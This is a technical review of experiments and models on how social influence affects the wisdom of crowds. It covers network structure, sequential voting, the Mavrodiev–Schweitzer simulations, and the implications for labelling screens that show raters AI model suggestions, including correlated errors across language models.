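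People who worked alone did not significantly improve on any question. In each chat condition, second answers were significantly more accurate than first answers on 75% of the questions. When people estimated the height of the tallest building, which was 2,723 feet, their typical error in one chat condition fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148. Chatting didn't help people estimate what percentage of Americans had a pet, and their typical error stayed at about 23 to 25 percentage points.

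Diversity fell too, on 81% of the questions when the researchers paid people for their own accuracy and on 88% when they paid for the accuracy of the group's median. Confidence rose on half the questions with individual pay and on only two of the 16 with group pay.

Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the benefit of sharing information outweighed the harm from losing independence. But their main comparisons use the errors of individual answers, which would tend to shrink whenever people's answers converge, even if the group's average did not change. When they applied the same measure to the Zürich data, they found that social influence had helped there too. This confirms Farrell's point but does not show whether the groups' averages improved.

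They found that on all 16 questions, the least accurate person in a group changed their answer more than the others did, and that on 12 of them, the most accurate person changed theirs less. This suggests a way for the average to improve, because if people who know less change their answers more, convergence can shift the average toward the people who know more.

In the earlier example, the three answers were 4, 7 and 10, and the true value was 6. When everyone moved halfway toward 7, the average stayed at 7. But if the person who said 10 moves all the way to 7 and the person who said 4 moves only to 5, the average falls to about 6.3.

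### Who is connected to whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, directly tested the effect of showing people an average, with much larger groups. They placed 1,040 people in networks of 40. Each person answered alone, then saw the mean answer of their connections and revised their own answer twice. Another 320 people, in control groups, could revise as often but saw nobody else's answers. Some questions asked for open-ended quantities, such as the calories in a meal or the number of coins in a bowl, and others asked for percentages, such as the share of a crowd wearing hats.

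In 13 of the networks, everyone was connected to four other people, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. Another 13 were stars, in which one person at the centre was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. The table shows the error of the group's mean answer, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers.

| What people saw | Error at first answer | Error at third answer |
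|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mean of four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person's answer, on the same side of the group's mean as the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person's answer, on the opposite side from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the networks where everyone had equal influence, the mean improved in 12 of 13 trials, even though the spread of answers shrank from 0.96 to 0.55. This is good evidence that a crowd can become more accurate while losing diversity. The reason appears to be that people with larger errors tended to make larger revisions, as Gürçay and colleagues' data suggest. Among people who were equally far from their neighbours' mean, the correlation between error and revision size was 0.25.

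The gain was small, though, and came mostly from the percentage questions. Averaging the trial results separately for each question type gives an improvement of about 0.10 for percentages and about 0.04 for open-ended quantities, which are more like the Zürich questions. An effect that small would have been very hard to detect in an experiment the size of Zürich's, so the two studies don't really conflict.

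In the star networks, everyone saw the same single answer, as raters do when they all see the same model suggestion. The group's mean could get much better or clearly worse, depending on which way the central answer pulled it. The mean could improve even if the central person was less accurate than the group. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central answer of 115 is further off than the mean but still pulls it in the right direction.

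Becker and colleagues also checked whether they could have picked a good person for the centre in advance. They could not, because people's accuracy on one type of question barely predicted their accuracy on another (the average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03). A developer choosing a model to make suggestions has an advantage, since they can test the model on similar items first.

Later work builds on this result. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes much of the confusion in this field to the assumption that influence must be either good or bad for crowds in general. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that network structure alone isn't enough to predict the outcome. The distribution of people's first answers also matters,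 as the skewed guesses in Zürich had already suggested.

### Votes cast one after another

In all of these experiments, people answered on their own before they saw anyone else's answer. Their independent answers were therefore already recorded, and social influence could only change later ones. A rater who sees a suggestion before labelling an item never gives an independent first answer.

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) had people choose between two possible answers to a question, one person after another. The questions included which of two areas in a picture was larger and whether the French Revolution started in 1776 or 1789. In the influence condition, each person saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. People in the independent condition did not see these counts.

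Early mistakes can spread in a sequence like this. If each person working alone would be right 70% of the time, the first two people are both wrong in 9% of groups. The third person then sees two votes for the wrong answer and may go along with them. If the third person does, the fourth sees three votes and has even more reason to follow, although the third vote may have added no new information.

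The researchers ran eight laboratory sessions. On the 25 questions that most people got right when working alone, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when people voted independently and in 160 when they could see the vote counts. Independent voting did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. Yet individual votes were more accurate when people could see the counts. This combination of more accurate individual votes and less accurate majorities is the pattern that matters most for labelling, and the experiment shows it directly.

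Frey and van de Rijt also ran the experiment online with groups of 100, to see whether longer sequences would correct themselves. The majority eventually recovered from early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves on difficult ones.

The results were different for questions that most people got wrong when working alone. In the online groups of 100, the majority was correct 9% of the time when people voted independently and 30% of the time when they could see the counts. In the laboratory the figures were 35% and 57.5%, although that difference could more easily be due to chance. In online groups of 15 there was no difference. Individuals in the large groups were right about 38% of the time when working alone and 37% when they saw the counts, so the gain did not come from better individual judgment. As Condorcet's theorem predicts, a large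 group of independent voters nearly always gets such questions wrong. When people can see the counts, a few correct early votes sometimes lead the group to the correct answer.

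## Models of how people move toward the answers they see

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing other answers helps a group, and each one covered only a few kinds of question. A simulation can vary one condition at a time, such as how strongly people respond to others or how far from the truth they start. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds*, simulated the three information regimes of the Zürich experiment, which Schweitzer helped run. They found that the effect of influence depends heavily on where the group starts. They also report stronger effects when people see every answer than when they see an average, but their equations don't allow a fair comparison of the two.

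### Two pulls and some noise

In the model, each simulated person $i$ has an opinion $x_i$, a positive number that starts at $x_i(0)$ and changes over time. Under aggregated information, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \alpha\,(\langle x\rangle - x_i) + \beta\,(x_i(0) - x_i) + A\,\xi_i(t)$$

The first term pulls the person's answer toward the group's current arithmetic mean, $\langle x\rangle$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this social influence. The second pulls it back toward their own first answer, with a strength $\beta$ that Mavrodiev and Schweitzer call individual conviction. Both pulls grow in proportion to distance. The last term is random noise of strength $A$, which represents changes of mind unrelated to other people. In the no-information condition, $\alpha$ is zero and opinions only fluctuate around their starting points.

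The noise in the simulations is tiny, so each opinion settles close to the point where the two pulls balance:

$$x_i = \frac{\alpha\langle x\rangle + \beta\,x_i(0)}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Suppose someone first answers 100 and the group's mean is 400. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, that person ends up at 200, a third of the way to the mean. Everyone else also keeps two thirds of their original distance from the mean, so the variance of the opinions falls to four ninths of its starting value. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ from 1 to 2, so under aggregated information nobody moves more than halfway to the mean.

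Under full information, each person responds to every opinion separately:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i) + \beta\,(x_i(0) - x_i) + A\,\xi_i(t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$'s opinion:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_k g_{ik}}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{|x_j-x_i|/\alpha}}$$

People give more weight to opinions near their own. This idea extends older "bounded confidence" models, in which people ignore any opinion that differs from theirs by more than a fixed amount. In this version, the weight decreases gradually as the difference grows.

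In this equation, for full information, $\alpha$ sets how quickly an opinion loses weight with distance, whereas under aggregated information it is the strength of the pull. Dividing by the sum makes each person's weights add up to one for any value of $\alpha$.

### Where the crowd starts

Mavrodiev and Schweitzer simulated 100 people and drew their first opinions from a log-normal distribution, which, like the Zürich guesses, has many low values and a few very high ones. They let the opinions settle and calculated collective error and group diversity from the logarithms of the answers, as Lorenz and colleagues had done. They tried three starting conditions, with the crowd's geometric mean far below the truth, slightly below it, or slightly above it.

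They present the results as colour maps. The table gives approximate figures for the aggregated regime, calculated from the balance formula with $\beta = 1$ and no noise.

| Starting geometric mean | Error, α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% below the truth | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 13% above the truth | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 10% below the truth | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.031 |

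Influence helps the crowd that starts far too low and harms the one that starts slightly too high. When the crowd starts slightly too low, mild influence brings it almost exactly to the truth, and stronger influence makes it overshoot. In all three cases, group diversity falls from 0.72 to 0.41, 0.25 and then 0.14 as influence increases.

Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ affects where opinions settle, so stronger conviction has the same effect as weaker influence. Conviction therefore helps a crowd that starts out nearly right stay accurate, but it limits how much a crowd that starts out badly wrong can improve.

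The simulations gave similar results for the wisdom-of-crowd indicator, which can reach 50 in a group of 100. It started at 43 for the crowd whose estimates were slightly too high and at 46 for the one whose estimates were slightly too low. It usually fell as influence grew, but moderate influence raised it for the crowd that was too low. The model can therefore produce either the range reduction that Lorenz and colleagues observed or its opposite.

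Mavrodiev and Schweitzer conclude that influence helps crowds that start far from the truth and mostly harms crowds that start close to it. But the effect also depends on whether the crowd starts too low or too high, because the geometric mean can only rise in this model. Their badly wrong crowd started too low. A crowd that started far too high would get worse, as their mathematical companion paper makes clear.

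Their abstract also states that influence improves a crowd only in rare cases. How rare these cases are depends on the starting conditions a researcher picks. For the pooled first answers from Zürich, where the geometric mean was too low on every question, the model predicts that a mild pull toward the arithmetic mean would have helped every time.

### Why one mean stays put and the other rises

In the companion paper, *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds*, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020) solve the aggregated equation by hand. Apart from noise, the arithmetic mean of people's opinions never moves. The differences between the opinions and their mean always add up to zero, so the upward and downward pulls cancel. The pull toward first answers can't move the mean either, since the mean is still where it began.

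The mean of the logarithms can change even when the arithmetic mean does not. Suppose two people answer 100 and 900, and each moves halfway to their mean of 500. Their new answers are 300 and 700, so the arithmetic mean is still 500. But the first person tripled their answer, while the second cut theirs by less than a quarter. The geometric mean, which is the exponential of the mean logarithm, therefore rises from 300 to about 458.

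The same thing happens in any group whose answers differ. A small change in $x_i$ changes its logarithm by that amount divided by $x_i$, so at the start the mean logarithm rises at the rate

$$\alpha\left(\langle x\rangle\left\langle \tfrac{1}{x}\right\rangle - 1\right)$$

This is positive for any set of positive numbers that aren't all equal. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) introduced the aggregated version of the model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*. To explain why the geometric mean rises, they point out that most people in a log-normal crowd are below the arithmetic mean, so more of them move up than down. But the geometric mean rises even when equal numbers move each way, as in the example of 100 and 900.

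The rise can go no further than the arithmetic mean, where everyone would end up if people had no conviction at all. In the simulated crowds, that is about 43% above the starting geometric mean. If the truth is above the arithmetic mean, more influence always helps. If the truth lies between the two means, strong influence can move the crowd past it, as could have happened on the Zürich question about population density.

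The result therefore depends on the simulated people moving toward an arithmetic mean while the researchers calculate error from a geometric one. If Mavrodiev and Schweitzer had scored the arithmetic mean, influence under aggregated information would have neither helped nor harmed accuracy in any of their simulations. The same would be true of a project that takes the arithmetic mean of scores from 1 to 5 if raters saw only their own group's mean, but not if they saw a number from outside the group, such as a model's score.

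The experiment by Jayles and colleagues comes close to removing the mismatch, because it showed people geometric means and scored their answers on a logarithmic scale. The group's median answer became slightly more accurate when people saw separate answers, but not when they saw an average. Jayles and colleagues attribute the improvement to an asymmetry that the simulations leave out. People followed others' answers more when those answers were higher than their own, which partly corrected the usual tendency to guess too low.

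### Are the effects stronger under full information?

Mavrodiev and Schweitzer report that every effect in their simulations was much stronger under full information, where people see every answer. Diversity fell drastically even when conviction was high, and the range of mild influence that helped a crowd whose answers were slightly low became much narrower. They suggest a psychological reason, which is that people who see every answer learn how many others disagree with them, while the average doesn't show them this.

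They also cite the Zürich experiment in support, saying it found that collective error rose and that this effect was stronger under full information. But in the published results, collective error did not rise, and the wisdom-of-crowd indicator dropped more under aggregated information.

The simulations don't settle the conflict, because they change the total strength of the pull along with the information. The companion paper describes a crowd with a mean opinion of 0.075 and a variance of 0.006, in which two people's opinions typically differ by about 0.06. An opinion 0.06 away gets 94% of the weight of an identical one when $\alpha = 0.5$, and 85% when $\alpha = 0.2$. Only rare, very high opinions lose much weight, so over most of the range that Mavrodiev and Schweitzer explored, each of the 100 opinions has a weight of roughly one hundredth.

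When all the weights are equal, the weighted sum in the full-information equation is $\langle x\rangle - x_i$. Apart from the factor $1/N$, the equation is then the same as the aggregated one with $\alpha$ at its maximum of 1. At a point on the colour maps where $\alpha$ is 0.2, the pull would be 0.2 under aggregated information and nearly 1 under full information. With $\beta = 1$, the weaker pull leaves 69% of the variance in people's opinions and the stronger one leaves about 25%. Full information would therefore seem to have a much larger effect even if the simulated people were responding to almost the same thing in both cases.

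Contrary to the paper's claim, the weights can't all grow in proportion to $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8, because they add up to one. Such growth would make the two regimes more comparable, but even if the weights weren't divided by their sum, the weight for a typical pair would rise only from about 0.43 to 0.48 over that range.

The factor $1/N$ is also puzzling. Taken literally, it divides the pull by 100 a second time, leaving a total of about 0.01. People would then keep about 99% of their distance from the mean, and diversity would hardly change. But Mavrodiev and Schweitzer report a drastic loss of diversity, so their program presumably did not combine this factor with weights that add up to one. The factor may be left over from the aggregated case, where it turns a sum over people into an average. Alternatively, the program may have kept $1/N$ but not divided by the sum of the weights.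 The total pull would then be a little under 0.5, which is stronger than the aggregated pull only when $\alpha$ is below that value. The first explanation fits the reported results better, but the equations don't show what the program did.

This check gives little reason to believe that seeing every answer is more harmful than seeing an average, but it doesn't prove that the two regimes have equal effects. Distance-dependent weights could matter a good deal if the crowd's opinions were further apart relative to $\alpha$. A fairer test would first adjust the two equations so that the total pull was the same.

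Direct evidence from people, however, suggests that they give others' answers more weight when they see an average than when they see the answers separately. Jayles and colleagues expressed each person's response as the weight they gave to the others' average answer when revising their own. When the others' answers were close to the person's own, this weight levelled off at about 0.36 for people who saw an average and at 0.16 or 0.17 for people who saw separate answers. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer anticipate the objection that people might trust an average more, and reply that an average is only a good guide when the opinions behind it are independent. That may be a reason not to rely on averages, but it doesn't show that people rely on them less.

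### How far people moved toward the displayed mean

The aggregated equation has better support than the full-information one, because researchers have tested its first term on real answers. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2013), in *Quantifying the effects of social influence*, went back to the Zürich students who saw the group's mean. For each question, they compared the change in a student's answer from one round to the next with the distance between the student's previous answer and the mean on the screen. They then fitted a straight line:

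$$\text{change in answer} = b_0 + b_1 \times (\text{mean} - \text{previous answer})$$

The slope $b_1$ is the share of any extra distance that students closed in one round. It was 0.27, 0.40, 0.46, 0.60, 0.83 and 0.97 across the six questions, and was statistically significant for each. Students who saw only their own answers showed no clear pattern. These results support the idea that the pull grows with distance. They also suggest that the simulations may have used too weak a pull for some questions, since the simulated people never move more than halfway, even in the long run.

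A few very large guesses probably affect these slopes too much, because a fitted line depends most on the points furthest from the centre. On the question with a slope of 0.97, the constant $b_0$ was −176. According to that line, a student whose answer was 100 below the mean would have lowered it by about 79, moving it further from the mean. The line therefore describes large corrections much better than ordinary ones.

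Mavrodiev and colleagues suggest that differences between people play no role in how they adjust their answers, but a single line fitted to everyone's pooled answers can't show that. If half the students ignored the mean and the other half moved all the way to it, the slope would be about 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway. Jayles and colleagues looked at individual responses and found that people often kept their first answer exactly, and that those who moved varied widely in how far they went.

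### When some people carry more weight

Everyone in Mavrodiev and Schweitzer's simulations has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, however accurate their first answer was. Mavrodiev and colleagues acknowledge in the 2012 paper that their result applies only when people's behaviour doesn't depend on how close they are to the truth. But in the experiments by Gürçay and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues, the people who were furthest off tended to change their answers most. This tendency can improve the average, and leaving it out is probably one reason the simulations so often show harm.

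Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, work out when this route succeeds. They assume that people's first answers are independent and right on average, but that some people are more precise than others. After the discussion, the group's average is a weighted average of the first answers, $\sum_i v_i x_i(0)$, where $v_i$ is person $i$'s share of the total influence. If person $i$'s first answer has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the group's expected squared error changes from

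$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \sum_i v_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

If two people's answers have variances of 1 and 2, their average has a variance of 0.75 when they have equal influence. The variance falls to its minimum, 0.67, when the more precise person has two thirds of the influence. It rises to 1 if that person has all the influence, and to 2 if the less precise person does. Unequal influence therefore helps when it favours the more accurate people, but not by too much. When everyone is equally precise, no unequal division of influence can improve the average.

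Tian and colleagues assume away shared bias, which was a large part of the error in Zürich. Pilgrim and Becker don't need that assumption. They show that the group's mean shifts, in standard deviations of people's first answers, by

$$c_v \times r$$

where $c_v$ measures how unequal people's influence is and $r$ is the correlation between influence and first answers. With equal influence, $c_v$ is zero and the mean stays where it is, which is the result that Mavrodiev and Schweitzer found for aggregated information. With unequal influence, the outcome depends on a balance between two tendencies. The mean moves toward the truth if influence goes mainly to people with accurate answers ("calibration"), and away from it if influence goes mainly to people whose answers are close to the group's average ("herding"). Strong calibration can still carry the mean past the truth, because the most accurate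 person may be further from it than the group's average was.

### One influential person and a lopsided crowd

Unequal influence can sometimes help even when the influential person knows no more than anyone else. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, an earlier version of their 2022 reanalysis, model this with a single number $\omega$. The group's final estimate is

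$$\omega\,x_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar{x}$$

where $x_1$ is the first answer of one influential person and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of everyone's first answers. They then ask how often this estimate is closer to the truth than $\bar{x}$ alone.

Giving one person extra influence often improves the estimate when a crowd's answers are lopsided. Suppose that the truth is 100, nine people answer 100 and one answers 1,100, so the mean is 200. If a randomly chosen person's answer gets a third of the weight and the mean gets the rest, there is a nine in ten chance that the estimate improves to about 167, because the extra weight on an answer of 100 reduces the effect of the extreme one. For log-normal answers, Almaatouq and colleagues find that concentrated influence is more likely to help when people tend to guess too high or when their answers are widely spread. Equal influence does better when answers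 are closer together and tend to be too low.

Their reanalysis covers 99 groups, 54 estimation tasks and 687 group estimates. For each task, they measured whether a log-normal curve or an ordinary bell curve better described people's first answers. The better the log-normal fit, the more often groups improved after exchanging answers. Errors were lower with concentrated influence when the log-normal curve fit better, and with equal influence when the bell curve did. A researcher can compare the fits without knowing the right answers. The comparison requires independent first answers, but past data may be enough because similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions.

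The theoretical result is about how often concentrated influence gives the better estimate, which Almaatouq and colleagues note is different from comparing average squared errors. In the example, there is a one in ten chance that the influential person is the one who said 1,100, which moves the estimate to 500. With concentrated influence, the expected squared error is 20,000, compared with 10,000 for the plain mean. If the influential person is a random member of the crowd, the expected squared error always goes up, because the estimate varies more without being any less biased. Concentrated influence is therefore a poor choice for anyone who cares about large errors, unless there is reason to think the influential person is more accurate than the rest.

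### When the group votes

All these models concern numerical estimates and, mostly, their averages. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* reports simulations in which people choose between options and the group decides by vote. In these simulations, influence helped the group pool its members' knowledge and improved its decisions.

Seeing the group's average before voting can make a majority vote more accurate, because the average reflects how far each estimate is from the threshold, which a vote ignores. Suppose three people must decide whether a quantity is above 50, and the truth is 55. Their private estimates are 40, 45 and 80. If they vote straight away, "below" wins by two to one. If they first see the mean of their estimates, which the third person's high estimate pulls up to 55, and each moves 70% of the way toward it, their estimates become 50.5, 52 and 62.5, and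 all three vote "above".

The benefit again depends on where the mean lies. If the third person had said 200 and the truth had been 42, the first vote would have been right, and moving toward the mean of 95 would have made all three wrong.

This helps explain why the simulations' results can differ in direction from those of the experiment by Frey and van de Rijt, where visible vote counts made majorities less accurate on the easier questions. A vote count doesn't show how close each earlier voter was to choosing differently.

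## How labelling interfaces compare with the information regimes

The three regimes come from experiments in which people learned about one another's answers. A model's suggestion is different because it comes from outside the group and stays the same whatever the raters think. The regimes are still useful for sorting labelling screens by how much they show, but they are a poor guide to where the raters' average will end up.

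### What raters learn from each screen

| Screen | What the rater learns | What the rater doesn't learn | Nearest regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind labelling | The item and the instructions | Anyone else's answer | No information |
| One model answer | A single label or score | Whether the model would give the same answer again | None |
| Several sampled answers, listed | Each answer, and how much they vary | Whether the samples share a mistake | Full information, but about one source |
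| Vote share or confidence score | The most common answer and how often it came up | The other answers, and the reasons for any of them | Aggregated information, but about one source |
| Other raters' labels | Each person's answer | Why they chose it | Full information |
| Other raters' average | The centre of the group's answers | How far apart the answers are | Aggregated information |
| Evidence without a verdict | Passages that a model picked out | The model's conclusion, and the passages it left out | None |

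Real labelling tools cover most of these rows. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues had some raters work blind, showed others the share of samples that agreed with the model's verdict, and gave others only search results and quotations. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* compared text suggestions with pre-highlighted labels.

Some labelling screens don't fit in one row. *GEB-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about recognising abstract structures in pictures, stories and mathematical statements, showed people models' predictions while they labelled items. For most kinds of item, the screen also offered a shortlist of four labels, which prioritised those the models had predicted. Raters used the full menu for only 0.8% of their submissions. A model can therefore affect a label by changing which options the rater sees. None of the regimes covers this effect, because the Zürich students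 could type any number.

A screen that shows only evidence also fits none of the regimes. Raters see nobody's answer, but everyone who labels the item reads the same passages, so one-sided passages may lead them all to the same wrong conclusion.

Labelling projects usually don't show raters each other's answers, so the best evidence for that row comes from forecasting. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams whose members could see each other's forecasts. Two members of the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. Forecasters who shared only the same training showed no such increase. Teammates may also have talked, so seeing each other's forecasts may not explain the whole increase.

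### A fixed source moves the average

Suppose that rater $i$ would give the score $x_i$ when working blind, and that the screen shows a score $m$. The rater ends up at a weighted average of the two:

$$y_i = w\,m + (1-w)\,x_i$$

Jayles and colleagues describe people's revisions with the same rule, applied to the logarithms of their estimates. Averaging over all the raters, and then subtracting that average from each score, gives

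$$\bar{y} = w\,m + (1-w)\,\bar{x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y_i - \bar{y} = (1-w)(x_i - \bar{x})$$

The first equation shows that the raters' mean moves a fraction $w$ of the way to the model's score. The second shows that every rater's distance from the mean shrinks by a factor of $1-w$, so group diversity shrinks by a factor of $(1-w)^2$.

If the screen instead shows the raters' own mean, so that $m = \bar{x}$, diversity shrinks as much as before. The mean does not change, as in the simulations of aggregated information.

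Suppose an item's true score is 6.0. The raters' blind scores have a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the model's score is 7.5, and the weight $w$ is 0.4. In the experiment by Jayles and colleagues, people gave a similar weight to an average, although those averages came from other people rather than a model.

| What raters see | Mean | Standard deviation | Average individual error | Collective error |
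|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2 | 1.5 | 2.29 | 0.04 |
| Their own mean | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| The model's 7.5 | 6.72 | 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.52 |

In this example, seeing the model's score cuts the raters' average individual error by about two fifths but makes the error of their mean 13 times as large. Any suggested score between about 2.7 and 8.7 would make individual raters more accurate on average, but only one between 5.2 and 6.2 would make their mean more accurate. The best suggestion would be 5.7, which errs in the opposite direction from the raters' original mean.

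As in the earlier examples, a suggestion does less damage when there are few raters. If a project draws three raters from this crowd, their expected collective error is about 0.79 with or without the suggestion. With five raters, the suggestion raises it from 0.49 to 0.68, and with twenty, it raises it from 0.15 to 0.56.

This is also only one item, and a model that scores too high here may score too low on the next. If the model's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the raters' errors, suggestions improve the mean as long as the model's mean squared error is less than $(2-w)/w$ times that of the raters' mean. With $w = 0.4$ the limit is four times, so the model's typical error can be up to twice as large as that of the raters' mean. The limit is lower when the model and the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

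### Closer to a star network than to either regime

The equation for the new mean has the same form as Almaatouq and colleagues' equation for a crowd with one influential member, with the model in that member's place. They cite earlier theoretical work showing that a crowd stays wise only if its most influential member's share of the influence shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. A model suggestion fails this condition because the model's share doesn't depend on the number of raters. With $w = 0.4$, the model has 40% of the influence on the mean whether there are five raters with 12% each or 100 raters with 0.6% each.

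Showing every rater the same suggestion centralises influence even more than the star networks that Becker and colleagues tested, because the person at the centre of those networks could see the others' mean and move toward it.

Another difference favours the model. In the equation by Almaatouq and colleagues, the influential person is a random member of the crowd and so has the crowd's biases on average, whereas a model comes from outside the crowd and may be more accurate than anyone in it.

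Raters usually see the model's answer once per item, whereas Mavrodiev and Schweitzer's simulated people keep adjusting to opinions that are also changing. Repeated exposure would widen the difference between showing raters the model's answer and showing them their own mean. If the raters in the example saw the model's 7.5 twice more, and each time moved 40% of the remaining distance, their mean would reach 7.2. If they saw their own mean instead, it would stay at 6.2 however many times they saw it.

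The derivation also assumes that everyone moves by the same fraction. If instead 40% of the raters copied the model outright and the rest ignored it, the mean would still move to 6.72, but the standard deviation would fall only to 1.32, and the average individual error would barely change, from 2.29 to 2.27. Real people seem to fall between these two cases. Many participants in the experiment by Jayles and colleagues didn't move at all, but nobody adopted an average of several answers exactly. So the loss of diversity doesn't reliably show how far a model has moved the raters' mean.

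### Labels are categories, and samples share a source

With labels such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", following a suggestion means copying it, because a rater can't move 40% of the way from one to the other. The earlier model with a copying rate therefore describes labelling better than a weighted average does.

The distinction between full and aggregated information is also less clear for categorical labels. A mean score hides the spread of answers, but a count of labels may preserve it. If a model chose "accurate" in seven of ten samples and "inaccurate" in three, a list of the ten labels adds nothing to that count unless it includes the reasons for each answer. When there are more than two possible labels, a list also shows more than a single confidence figure, since 65% confidence in "accurate" doesn't show whether the other samples were "disputed" or "inaccurate". People may react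 differently to ten lines on a screen than to one, even when the content is the same.

A bigger problem is that the mean on the Zürich screens summarised 12 people who had first answered separately, while a vote share from 50 samples summarises one model. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that repeated samples can satisfy the theorem's independence condition exactly. If the model and its settings stay fixed, each sample for a given item is a separate draw from the same distribution. But the majority then converges on whichever label the model is most likely to give for that item. If the model gives one label 70% of the time, that label will almost always win the majority of 50 samples, and the screen will show a confidence of about 70% whether the label is right or wrong.

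Repeated samples therefore remove little of a model's error. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a program was correct. The median correlation between runs of the same model was 1.00 (mean 0.84), and taking the majority of three runs hardly reduced the loss from errors. A vote share shows the rater how consistent the model is. It is a good guide to accuracy only if the developer has checked it against known answers, as Jain and colleagues did.

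### Do several models restore independence?

Asking different models may not fix this, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

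Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing more accurate models may therefore increase the overlap in their mistakes. In one unusual case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

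The 60% figure describes which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, not how often they fail on the same item. With only two labels, two wrong answers always match, so all that matters is how often the models fail on the same item. With more labels, the choice of wrong answer also matters, because wrong votes spread over several options can lose to a smaller number of right ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them, but you can't tell which from the votes alone.

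Numerical answers have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models had an average correlation of 0.83 when the models made rough estimates of quantities. The correlation was about 0.65 with methods that give extreme items less weight. At 0.65, however many such models are combined, they are equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones.

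Li and Hai work out what this does to a large panel's vote. They treat each model's judgment as the sum of a part that all the models share and a part of its own, with $\rho$ as the shared fraction of the variance. A large panel averages out the separate parts but keeps the shared one. If each model is right with probability $p$, above one half, the error rate of the majority falls no lower than

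$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For open-weight models from different families, $\rho$ was about 0.6 on average. With $p = 0.8$, a single model is wrong 20% of the time and an unlimited panel is still wrong 14% of the time. (This $\rho$ is a correlation between underlying judgments, not between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't belong in the formula for the effective number of raters.)

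Hard items alone could cause some of this overlap. Li and colleagues found 38 items in one dataset that all 32 of their models got wrong, when far fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They note that differences in difficulty can produce such clusters. Kohli tried to adjust for difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, and found that it explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main test. On the other two datasets of the same kind, the best single model beat the panel of nine by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

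### Independent models wouldn't make the raters independent

Even if a developer found five models with independent errors, raters who all saw the models' combined answer would share any error left in it. Combining models usefully makes the suggestion more accurate, but it doesn't make the raters' errors independent. In the earlier example, five raters each moved halfway toward the answer of a model as accurate as a single rater. The table extends this example to several equally accurate models, with the variance of one rater's errors set to 1.

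| What the five raters see | Variance of their mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| The same single model | 0.30 |
| The average of five models, correlation 0.65 | 0.23 |
| The average of five models, independent errors | 0.10 |

If errors were independent, showing the suggestion would halve the variance that remains under blind labelling. At an error correlation of 0.65, showing the average of five models' answers is better than showing a single model's answer but worse than showing nothing. Showing the average and showing nothing are equally good at a correlation of 0.5.

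The raters' mean would be the same if each rater saw a different model's score instead of the average of all five, because the same five scores would enter the sum with the same weights. But the raters would still disagree where the models did, so their disagreement would remain somewhat useful as a warning. This seems like an easy improvement, if people give a single model's score the same weight as an average of five.

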